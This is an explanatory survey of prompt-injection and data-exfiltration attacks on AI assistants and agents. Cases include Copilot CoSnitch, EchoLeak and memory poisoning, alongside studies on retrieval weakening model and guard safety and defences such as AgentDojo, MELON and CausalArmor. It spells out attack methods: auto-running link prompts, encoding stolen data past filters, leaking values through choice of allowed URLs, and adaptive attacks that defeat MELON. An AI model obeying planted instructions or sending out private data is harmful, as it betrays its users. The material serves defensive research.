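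Microsoft's 4 June notice for CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10. The attack requires the victim to click, and the score is based on an attacker being able to steal data but not change or destroy it. The notice lists the flaw as fully fixed and not exploited.

### CoSnitch: a page request that carried data out

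Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a leak from Copilot Personal that the company reported in December 2025, while Microsoft was still repairing Reprompt. Microsoft released the final fixes on 18 August 2026. CoSnitch also starts with a link containing a prompt. By itself, such a link only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter, but an undocumented setting made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. One of its answers named the setting and described how Microsoft had disabled it, but the setting still worked when the researchers tried it.

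Copilot could then search any account the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. In one test it found an email containing a password. Following the prompt, Copilot added what it had found to a web address and used its page-fetching tool to request the page for a summary. That request delivered the data to the attacker.

Two assumptions failed here. The first was that any search of the user's accounts came from the user. The second was that the tool Microsoft had built to fetch web pages only brought data in. Each page request also sends out an address, and nothing stopped Copilot from sending one it had just built from private email. The researchers could also encode the data first, which Varonis says helps avoid filters that search outgoing requests for passwords.

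An assistant could open only addresses that are already known, which would block any address newly assembled from someone's data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses OpenAI's version of this remedy and a weakness in it. An attacker can plant instructions that assign a meaning to each of many known addresses, then see which one the assistant opens. If the attacker has 1,024 permitted pages, one visit can reveal which of 1,024 possible values is correct, and two visits in a known order can distinguish more than a million values, enough for a six-digit login code. The remedy still helps because stealing a long document this way would take many visits. Embrace The Red also suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address more than once in a session.

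Varonis found a separate flaw that let hidden text on a web page add an attacker's instructions to Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The attack did not need a prompt in a link. Greshake and colleagues had shown this in a mock application in 2023. The instructions applied to every later conversation until the user found and deleted them, even if the user changed their password. In one demonstration, the altered memory led Copilot to describe a known security flaw as posing no risk. A check on the summary would have missed the attack, because the harmful step was the change to the memory.

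Microsoft rates CoSnitch as critical, with a score of 8.8. The score is higher than SearchLeak's because it also includes serious damage to the user's data and to the service's operation. Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited, and Varonis has seen no evidence to the contrary. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Varonis also says that these requests look just like Copilot's ordinary web page requests on the network.

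### Why the way in doesn't matter to a check on the way out

EchoLeak's instructions and the hidden text that changed Copilot's memory both arrived in retrieved content. SearchLeak, Reprompt and the data theft in CoSnitch each began when the user clicked a link, so Copilot received the attacker's prompt as if the user had typed it.

This difference weakens defences at the input. A screen for retrieved content doesn't examine the user's message. Training a model to rank its sources may make things worse, because the model gives a user's message more authority than an email. A guardrail that compares the answer with the user's request doesn't help either, because the recorded request is for exactly what the attacker wants.

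EchoLeak and SearchLeak began differently but ended in almost the same way, when a permitted Microsoft service passed on private data in an image address. If an output guardrail that checks destinations had blocked the request carrying that data, it would have stopped both attacks without needing to know where the instructions came from. It would have removed the attacker's way to send data out, which is the third part of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

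### What removing links and images costs the user

The simplest and safest policy is to show no links or images at all. Google did this in 2023 after a researcher got one of its developer tools to leak a conversation through an image, as Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* recounts. But the policy would make a search assistant much less useful, because opening the linked sources is the easiest way to check whether an answer is true.

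Google's design for Gemini is less drastic. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published two days after EchoLeak became public, Gemini never displays images from outside addresses, so the EchoLeak method doesn't work on it. Gemini keeps most links, but replaces suspicious ones with a short removal notice and leaves the rest of the answer in place. A user who asks for a summary of an illustrated newsletter therefore doesn't see the pictures, while a false alarm about a link removes only that link.

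Google checks the remaining links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. The security company Checkmarx points out that this removes only links already known to be bad, and that an attacker can set up a new server in minutes. Checkmarx also reports that Google does not consider a full fix for clickable links feasible.

Microsoft's published design blocks images that could carry data out and certain untrusted links. Where the design can't rule out harm, it requires the user's approval. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft accepts that this makes the product less convenient. When Checkmarx showed that Copilot Chat could leak data without the user clicking anything, Microsoft did not commit to a fix because it did not consider the problem a vulnerability.

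Organisations can also restrict what Copilot reads. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak let organisations keep outside messages out of some answers. This stops an attacker's email from influencing those answers, but it also excludes emails from customers, which the employee may need.

Google has also tried a warning page in Colab, its service for writing and running code in a browser. Clicking a link in an AI answer brings up a confirmation page before the browser opens another site. Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own sites skipped this step, so an attacker could still send someone straight into a Google Meet call. Even when the page appears, it helps only if the user can tell something is wrong with the address. Encoded stolen data looks like a long string of letters and digits, which many harmless addresses also contain.

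## Harmless documents that change both the answer and the check

The attacks on Bing Chat, Grok and Copilot all needed someone to plant instructions or send a link, but ordinary documents with no hidden text can also change what a model is willing to answer. In 2025, one research group measured this effect on models that answer questions, and another measured it on the guard models that check their answers.

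### Harmful answers from safe documents

Many companies use a search program to add relevant passages from a collection of documents to the model's context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It tends to make answers more accurate and easier to verify, but *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study done at the financial data company Bloomberg, found that it made most models' answers less safe.

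In the study, eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama and Mistral models, answered 5,592 harmful questions twice, first without documents and then with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched each question's wording. Llama Guard 2, a successor to Meta's first guard model, then labelled the answers. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly by giving many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from seven of sixteen risk categories to all sixteen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with very low rates of unsafe answers both with and without documents.

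Llama-3-8B gave most of its harmful answers when the Wikipedia paragraphs it received had been judged safe. To test whether Wikipedia supplied the harmful information, An and colleagues had two models look for harmful answers in the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe by this measure. Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer 31.5% of the time with unsafe sets and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. Even the rate with safe sets was about 26 times its rate without documents. Because safe sets were so much more common, they accounted for 82% of its harmful answers.

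An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade a pursuit. In other cases it added harmful material from its training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents and it had not given that material when asked without them. They suspect that safety training is part of the cause, because it mostly uses questions without documents and a request to summarise sources looks like a different task, but they did not test this directly. They also found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and that more paragraphs usually made it worse.

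The models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them. Gemma-7B looked like an exception because it was bad at using documents, so they barely affected it. A model that can't find the answer in its documents gives fewer harmful answers, but also fewer useful ones. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, Gemma-7B was right 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time, while Llama-3-8B was right 65.2% of the time and refused 1.1%.

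Although retrieval helped attackers in some respects, most jailbreak prompts that the researchers optimised against Llama-3-8B without documents failed once the model received documents. Test results from one setting are therefore a poor guide to the other.

### How far the effect extends

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) later confirmed that one retrieved document was enough to weaken a model's safety and that a much more accurate search program did not restore it. Retrieval made no significant difference on 250 harmless prompts. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that save records of past tasks and retrieve them later. The records mostly describe how to get things done, and even harmless ones can lead an agent to carry out a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

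*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), the most careful follow-up, limits Bloomberg's finding. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions written to be answerable from Wikipedia. Each model received no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or documents on unrelated subjects such as gardening. All five gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained them. Ministral-3-8B, for instance, answered 26% of the questions correctly without documents and 91% with a document containing the answer.

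When the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, the results for Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell to roughly their levels without documents, or lower. Phi-4 gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Only Qwen-2.5-7B clearly behaved as Bloomberg's experiment suggests. One of its answers included a statement that the documents lacked the information, followed by the dangerous details. Without documents, it had refused the same question.

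Unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour in every model, so a longer context can't be the whole explanation. But the models often declined because the documents didn't contain the answer, and such a refusal may disappear once someone adds a document that does. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue for counting these refusals separately from refusals on principle.

The two experiments used different models, which may explain much of the disagreement. Bloomberg's labelling may also have contributed, because it counted a set of documents as safe unless two models both labelled it harmful, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained the answer. There is strong evidence that models pass on harmful information from documents, but weaker evidence that harmless documents make models refuse less often, and this second effect seems to vary a lot between models. Most of the models in both experiments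 were small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026.

Training can reduce the problem. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained search agents with rewards for good answers and safe search queries, and penalties for unsafe queries. These agents gave over 90% fewer harmful answers than agents trained only to be useful, and answered ordinary questions about as well. *SafeSearch* tested this only on very small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

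### Guard models that change their verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that the documents often change an output guardrail's judgement too, so the guardrail may miss the additional harmful answers.

Eight models answered 6,795 harmful questions, each accompanied by five Wikipedia passages, producing 54,179 answers. Five guard models then judged each answer twice, first with the question alone and then with the question and the passages. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards. Since the answer was identical both times, a reliable guard would have given the same verdict.

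On average, the guards changed their verdict on 8.4% of the answers. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-oss-20B was the least stable. The researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the same guards screened the questions instead of the answers, they changed their verdict 10.9% of the time, and 72% of those changes were for the worse. Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards for answers but the least stable of all five guards for questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard that screens inputs well will also screen outputs well.

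She and colleagues then varied the documents to look for the cause, but no single property explained the effect. One passage was enough to change many verdicts, and ten changed only a few more. Irrelevant passages changed somewhat fewer verdicts than relevant ones for four of the five guards when judging answers. A different search program reduced the changes for most guards but didn't eliminate them.

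The guards tended to judge questions safe. When the researchers repeated the input test with harmless questions, most of the changed verdicts corrected false alarms. Encyclopaedia text therefore seems to make a guard model more likely to judge a question safe, whether or not it is. This explanation fits the results for answers less well, because 46.5% of the 200 changed verdicts on answers that the researchers examined had gone from safe to unsafe.

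Two simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning before each verdict reduced the rate at which GPT-oss-120B changed its verdicts on answers by about 1.5 percentage points, but GPT-oss-20B often reached its output limit before giving a verdict. Telling the guards to ignore the documents made all five more consistent when judging answers. When judging questions, however, four of the five then had a larger share of verdict changes for the worse.

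A different guard design may do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards by adding uninformative filler to harmful text. Several conventional guards missed more harm when the words that revealed it came early and a lot of filler followed, but a new guard called LLaDA-Guard did almost equally well wherever those words appeared. Its verdict on an answer also changed with the user's prompt in only 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for several other guards. The filler was simpler than real retrieved text, so this evidence is encouraging but indirect.

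Different guards can also give different results on the same answers, even without any documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three guards label the same set of answers. On questions about fraud, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8%, and WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, flagged 16.2%. A company worried about fraud would get almost no protection from ShieldGemma, although it was the most sensitive of the three to answers about explosives.

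### Checking an answer against its sources

Some output guardrails can't work without the retrieved documents. A groundedness check, like the one in NeMo Guardrails, tests whether those documents support the answer. Developers use it mainly to catch hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact.

Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, describe a simple version. Their assistant answers engineers' questions about European train-control specifications, one of which runs to 701 pages. An embedding model converts the answer and each retrieved passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For an answer *a* and a passage *d*, the system computes the cosine similarity:

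cos(*a*, *d*) = (*a* · *d*) / (|*a*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts on the same subject usually score high. If the average similarity over all the passages is below 0.5, the system gives the user a fixed message instead of the answer. An earlier check compares the question with the passages in the same way, with a threshold of 0.3, to reject questions that have little to do with railways.

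Averaging the similarities can make the system block a good answer. Suppose the system retrieves three passages and the answer comes entirely from one of them. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.47 and the system blocks the answer. Using the highest similarity instead would allow it. Testers of the first release complained that the fixed message appeared when it wasn't needed. After Russo and colleagues changed the search method and the model's prompt, the testers noticed an improvement.

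A more serious weakness is that two texts can be similar in meaning but disagree on a fact. "The train must stop within 500 metres" and "The train must stop within 800 metres" have almost the same vector. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a score that combined embedding similarity with two related measures, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of unsupported answers. When the unsupported answers came from other questions, the check separated them perfectly from the good ones. When they were plausible mistakes by ChatGPT, the check also flagged every good answer. Embedding similarity alone did no better.

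A language model can compare the statements themselves. On the same ChatGPT mistakes, GPT-4o-mini had a false alarm rate of 7% but caught 67% of the unsupported answers. Sinha estimated that embeddings would flag about 78% of the good answers even with the threshold relaxed to catch the same proportion of unsupported ones. A check like the one in the railway system is therefore useful for detecting that an answer is off topic, but it isn't reliable enough to verify a braking distance.

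Companies can also buy a groundedness check. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced one in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024). According to its documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the service scores each answer for agreement with the source and for relevance to the question. Suppose the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "London" would score low on agreement, while "The capital of the UK is London" would agree with the source but score low on relevance. The developer sets a minimum for each score, and the service blocks answers that fall below either minimum.

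The service accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of answer. Its default version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including a reasonable inference or a friendly remark, and AWS says this version doesn't support conversation. A newer version allows reasoning and conversation. When an application streams an answer, the user may receive all of it before the service marks it as irrelevant.

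### A poisoned answer that passes

Suppose a tool-hire company's assistant answers questions using manufacturers' manuals and tips sent in by customers. An attacker can often get text into such a collection through ordinary channels, such as the product reviews and support tickets that Ahmed and colleagues mention. Here, an attacker submits a tip falsely claiming that the maker of a petrol generator has changed its advice, and that users no longer need to let the engine cool before refuelling. The tip contains no instructions to the assistant.

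A customer asks how long to wait before refuelling. The search program finds a tip that there is no need to wait, but misses the manual page that gives the wait as fifteen minutes. The assistant repeats the tip, and following it could start a fire. A groundedness check accepts the reply because it matches the source. If the assistant had ignored the tip and recommended fifteen minutes from general knowledge, a strict check would probably have blocked the safe answer for contradicting its source.

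Retrieving the manual as well might not solve the problem, because the AWS service evaluates all its sources together and could find support for either answer. Adding a groundedness check can also leave the documents unscreened, because by default, text that a developer marks as a source goes only to that check and skips the service's other filters, including the one that detects prompt attacks. The developer has to mark the text a second time for those filters to check it too.

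The same check can still catch an answer that isn't based on the documents. Say another customer complains that the generator keeps cutting out. The documents advise adding oil, but the assistant draws on its training and explains how to bypass the low-oil sensor. None of the documents mentions a bypass, so a strict check would give the answer a low score and block it, even if it didn't recognise that the advice is dangerous. This resembles the cases in Bloomberg's experiment where models were given safe documents but added harmful material of their own. Better models still need this check, since *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that leading models answering scientific questions still drew on memory instead of the retrieved text.

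The railway system's method would probably miss the sensor answer, because that answer is still about generators and oil. Even a check that compares statements could miss the advice on evading the police. The advice took its facts about GPS from the document and changed only their purpose, so a check that allows inferences might accept it as a fair one.

### Whether to show the check the documents

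Retrieved documents can affect an output guardrail that reads them. Harmless passages change some of its verdicts, planted instructions may control it, and a groundedness check judges the answer against any false statements the documents contain. A guard model may also read less of a long input than the main model does, and so miss the passage that shaped the answer.

Without the documents, a guardrail can check whether an answer sounds dangerous but not what it was based on. It may flag the refuelling advice as unsafe, but it would miss a false price like that of the bin subscription. A groundedness score can also be misleading when there are no documents. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a near-perfect score of 0.978 for answers written without documents and roughly 0.90 for answers written with them. The scoring tool checked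 only for contradictions with the source, and the answers written without documents had no source to contradict.

Using two separate checks is a reasonable compromise. An exchange classifier can judge the question and answer for harm without reading the documents, so the documents can't affect its result. A groundedness check compares the answer with the documents. This requires an extra check on every answer, and some poisoned answers will still pass both because they sound harmless and agree with a source.

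Catching those requires checking the documents themselves. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating AI systems, includes tests of whether a source was current on the relevant date, whether the user had permission to see it, and whether the citations exist and support the answer. These tests don't use a language model, so persuasive wording in a document has no effect on them. A live system could compare dates and permissions the same way and give a manufacturer's manual priority over a customer's tip. None of this would catch a false statement in a current document from an approved source.

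## AgentDojo: checking each action against the user's request

Before an agent can pay a bill or delete a file, the model has to write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software outside the model carries out the call, so a guardrail can check it first and block it. The call may look harmless by itself, like the $3 payments in Zscaler's tests, so the guardrail has to compare it with the user's request.

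Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the test environment in which researchers have compared most checks of this kind.

### Four simulated workplaces

AgentDojo simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, calendar and files. An agent gets some of the 70 tools and one of 97 tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file or inviting a colleague whose email address is on her website. The longest tasks need 18 tool calls.

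The test inserts attacks into parts of the simulated data that an outsider could realistically have written, such as the body of an email. The attackers have 27 goals, including sending as much money as possible to their own account, obtaining a security code, and booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four workplaces together give 629. By 2026 there were over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

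After each run, a program inspects the simulated bank or mailbox to check, for example, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The third measure, the attack success rate, means little without the other two, because an agent could resist every attack by never using its tools.

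In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. The more capable models were generally easier to attack, perhaps because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

### One bill and two transfers

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks an agent to pay the electrician's bill that came by email. The email contains a bill for £240 and an account number, but someone has tampered with it and added a hidden instruction to send £900 to a different account. The agent reads the email and plans both transfers. A good guardrail would allow the £240 transfer and stop the £900 one, although both are ordinary payments to accounts named in the same email.

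### AlignmentCheck: a second model reads the reasoning

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of guardrails released by Meta (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). A second language model receives the user's request, the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls, and judges whether the agent is still working towards the user's goal. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* describes this as an audit of the whole task record, guided by a few examples in the second model's prompt. If the agent has strayed, LlamaFirewall stops it.

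Before the £900 transfer, the agent might write that the email requires another payment. The second model compares that claim with the owner's request, finds that the owner mentioned only a bill, and stops the transfer. The £240 payment fits the request and goes through.

The result depends on how the agent explains its action. If the hidden passage describes the £900 as a deposit that the electrician needs before accepting the balance, the agent may repeat this in its reasoning, and the second model has to decide whether electricians normally ask for deposits. The attacker can therefore influence the check even if the second model never reads the email.

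*Cybersecurity for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in Meta's private test set, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If one task in a thousand contained an attack, that rate would produce about 25 false alarms for every real attack. On AgentDojo, the full LlamaFirewall system cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%. Much of that drop came from PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that screens the input. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that PromptGuard 2 cut the rate to 7.5% by itself.

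PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters and takes little compute to run. AlignmentCheck used a large model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has to read a record that grows with every step, so checking long tasks takes a lot of compute. Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in its own products.

### MELON: the same step without the request

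Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reasoned that an agent obeying a planted instruction should do much the same thing whatever the user asked for, whereas the next action of an agent obeying the user should depend on the request. Their approach avoids judging explanations.

MELON therefore runs each step twice. The real run has the owner's request and the email. The masked run keeps the email but replaces the request with a neutral one to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. It also omits the agent's earlier actions so that the model doesn't continue their pattern. In the masked run, the model reads the hidden passage and proposes a bank transfer of £900. MELON stores this call without executing it. When the real run also proposes sending £900, MELON finds the match and ends the task.

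The list is necessary because the two runs may reach the attacker's instruction at different times. The real agent may pay the electrician first, while the masked run has no other task and goes straight to the £900 payment. MELON compares two calls by turning each into a short description and computing the cosine similarity of their vectors. It flags an attack if the similarity is above 0.8. The railway assistant used the same measure to compare answers with documents, and the measure has a similar weakness here. Zhu and colleagues note that a lower threshold could confuse a payment to a friend with a payment to an attacker.

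MELON could also block the legitimate £240 payment. An electrician's bill normally includes a request for payment, which the masked run may treat as an instruction and follow. The real payment would then match the masked run's, and MELON would end the task. In tests with GPT-4o, MELON wrongly stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably consider these real security risks, but people want agents partly for this kind of work.

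With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. The success rate of the most effective attack fell from 51% to just under 1%. Benign utility dropped from 80% to 68%, but repeating the user's request in the prompt together with MELON recovered most of that loss. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and therefore the cost, although the two runs can happen at the same time.

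Checking the agent's actions with MELON was less disruptive than screening retrieved text for injections. When GPT-4o did the screening, it stopped the task even if the agent would have ignored the attack, and utility under attack fell to 21%, compared with 59% for MELON. Another defence had the model choose its permitted tools in advance. No attack succeeded against this defence on o3-mini, but the agent completed only 4% of the harmless tasks.

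Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed with three different models. In 48 of them, the attack worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so MELON had no harmful tool call to match. The false bank account in the email summary would get past MELON in the same way.

### CausalArmor: which text is driving the action

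*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, starts from the same idea as MELON but measures how much each part of the context contributes to an action. It runs this check only before actions with serious consequences, such as sending, writing or executing something, and skips it for actions such as reading an email.

For a planned action *Y*, a context *C* and a part of that context *X*, the influence of *X* is

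influence(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

where *P* is the probability that the model chooses the action. If removing a part makes the action much less likely, that part has a large influence. CausalArmor calculates this for the user's request and for each tool result. By default, it flags any tool result with more influence than the request. A developer can add a margin to flag more of them.

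Suppose the probability of the £900 transfer is 0.8 with the full context. Removing the owner's request lowers it only to 0.6, because the hidden passage is enough to prompt the transfer, but removing the email lowers it to 0.001. The request's influence is ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.3, and the email's is ln(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7, so CausalArmor flags the email.

The probability of the £240 payment could be 0.9 with the full context, 0.05 without the request, and 0.0001 without the email, since the account number appears nowhere else. The influences would then be 2.9 for the request and 9.1 for the email, so CausalArmor would flag the email again. Kim and colleagues found that the request usually dominates in harmless tasks, but a payment whose details all come from a document may be an exception.

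A false alarm does less harm in CausalArmor than in MELON because it doesn't end the task. CausalArmor gives the flagged text, the user's request and the planned action to another model, which removes any instructions from the text and keeps the facts. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, since that reasoning may already support making the transfer. The agent then chooses its action again. With the £900 instruction gone and the bill intact, it should pay only the electrician. Without the deletion step, the average attack success rate was 1.75% instead of 0.29%.

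Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities the formula needs, so CausalArmor estimates them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which can process all the versions of the context together. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, agents took 22% to 30% longer with CausalArmor than without a defence.

Kim and colleagues ran MELON on the same tasks with minor changes to its code. These are the results for AgentDojo's main attack, with the time for harmless tasks shown relative to no defence:

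| Model | Check | Benign utility | Time | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 49.5% | 2.21 | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 50.9% | 0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | MELON | 74.3% | 2.31 | 41.4% | 0.2% |
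| Claude 4 Sonnet | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 83.7% | 0.0% |

Both checks stop nearly all the attacks, but the agent completes many more tasks under attack with CausalArmor, which removes the injection and lets the agent continue. The attack rarely worked on Claude 4 Sonnet even without a check, which shows how far models had improved since 2024. On that model, MELON lowered benign utility by 15 percentage points and the attack success rate by only about 2. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account.

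Kim and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that an attack succeeds at any point in a task:

*P*(success) ≤ *T* × *m* × e^−(β + γ)

Here *T* is the number of steps and *m* is the number of harmful actions available. The term β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action. With ten steps and five harmful actions, the limit is 0.2% if β and γ add up to 10, but 34% if they add up to 5. The formula holds only if γ is positive, which means the cleaning must have worked. An attacker would try to make the cleaning fail, and CausalArmor carries out the agent's second choice without checking it again.

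Measuring one text at a time can also miss influence that several texts share. If two emails push the agent towards the same transfer, for example, removing either one may change little. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction thinly enough to avoid detection. They think this would be hard in practice because some sentence usually has to trigger the action, and CausalArmor did well against attacks that took several steps.

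### Attackers who study the defence

All these AgentDojo results come from prewritten attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned against relying on a fixed set, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference it makes when attackers can revise their attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Automated programs and human attackers repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results of earlier attempts. More than 500 people took part in a competition.

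Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two defences that work by changing the prompt had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but over 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The human participants together broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

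MELON also did badly. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it a full description. The successful attacks triggered the harmful action in the real run but not in the masked one, so MELON found no match between the two. An attacker can write a planted instruction whose effect depends on what the user asked for, which MELON's designers had assumed wouldn't happen.

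This also weakens the mathematical guarantee that Zhu and colleagues offer for an extended version of MELON. It uses *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral request, and averages their results. If a real attack produces an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the probability of missing the attack is at most

e^(−2*n*(μ − θ)²)

With 100 masked runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%. However, the formula applies only if the runs are independent and μ stays above θ. All the runs use the same model and the same planted text, so an attack that succeeds in one is likely to succeed in many others. An adapted attack also lowers μ, possibly below θ. A hundred masked runs would also take a lot of compute.

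Nasr and colleagues also defeated PromptGuard, LlamaFirewall's input screen, more than 90% of the time, but they did not test AlignmentCheck. Their conditions favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, for some detectors, could see the detector's confidence after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues defend these conditions as standard in computer security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because many real attackers are less sophisticated.

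Later work has only partly answered this criticism. Kim and colleagues added two attacks that Gemini 3 Pro wrote after seeing the standard one fail. They also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a simulated shop in which another language model reads the conversation and writes new injections to suit it. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate there from 89% to 3.7%. This attacker adapts to the conversation, but it does not study CausalArmor and revise its attacks until they succeed. Kim and colleagues advise companies to keep the details of the smaller model secret, or to change it from time to time, because an attacker with a copy could test attacks on it.

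Defences that don't depend on a model's judgement may withstand attacks better. Progent applies fixed rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, so a rule could limit payments to approved accounts. Progent withstood an adaptive test on AgentDojo, which Toyoda and colleagues describe as the only published adaptive test of this type of defence. However, the test used only one attack template.

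### What safeguards add to a trained model

Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5, and tests its models against attackers who adapt. The card gives results with and without additional safeguards, so readers can separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model's own training.

In the coding test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards and with the models reasoning before they acted, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Safeguards reduced these rates to 2.09% and 0.18%. Changing the model cut the success rate by a factor of about twelve, and adding safeguards cut it by a factor of about three. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier models, which may explain part of the difference between the two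 models.

The safeguards in this test were probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. This is input screening, so the test doesn't measure what an output guardrail adds.

Only the browser test included a check on actions. Professional testers attacked the model in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The product's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it takes effect. Anthropic designed them to fail independently, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, the result The Decoder reported. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 81 to 1.

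In this test, the safeguards made more difference than the change of model. Anthropic did not report separate figures for the probes and the action classifier, so the classifier's contribution is unclear. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but a small risk could remain. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

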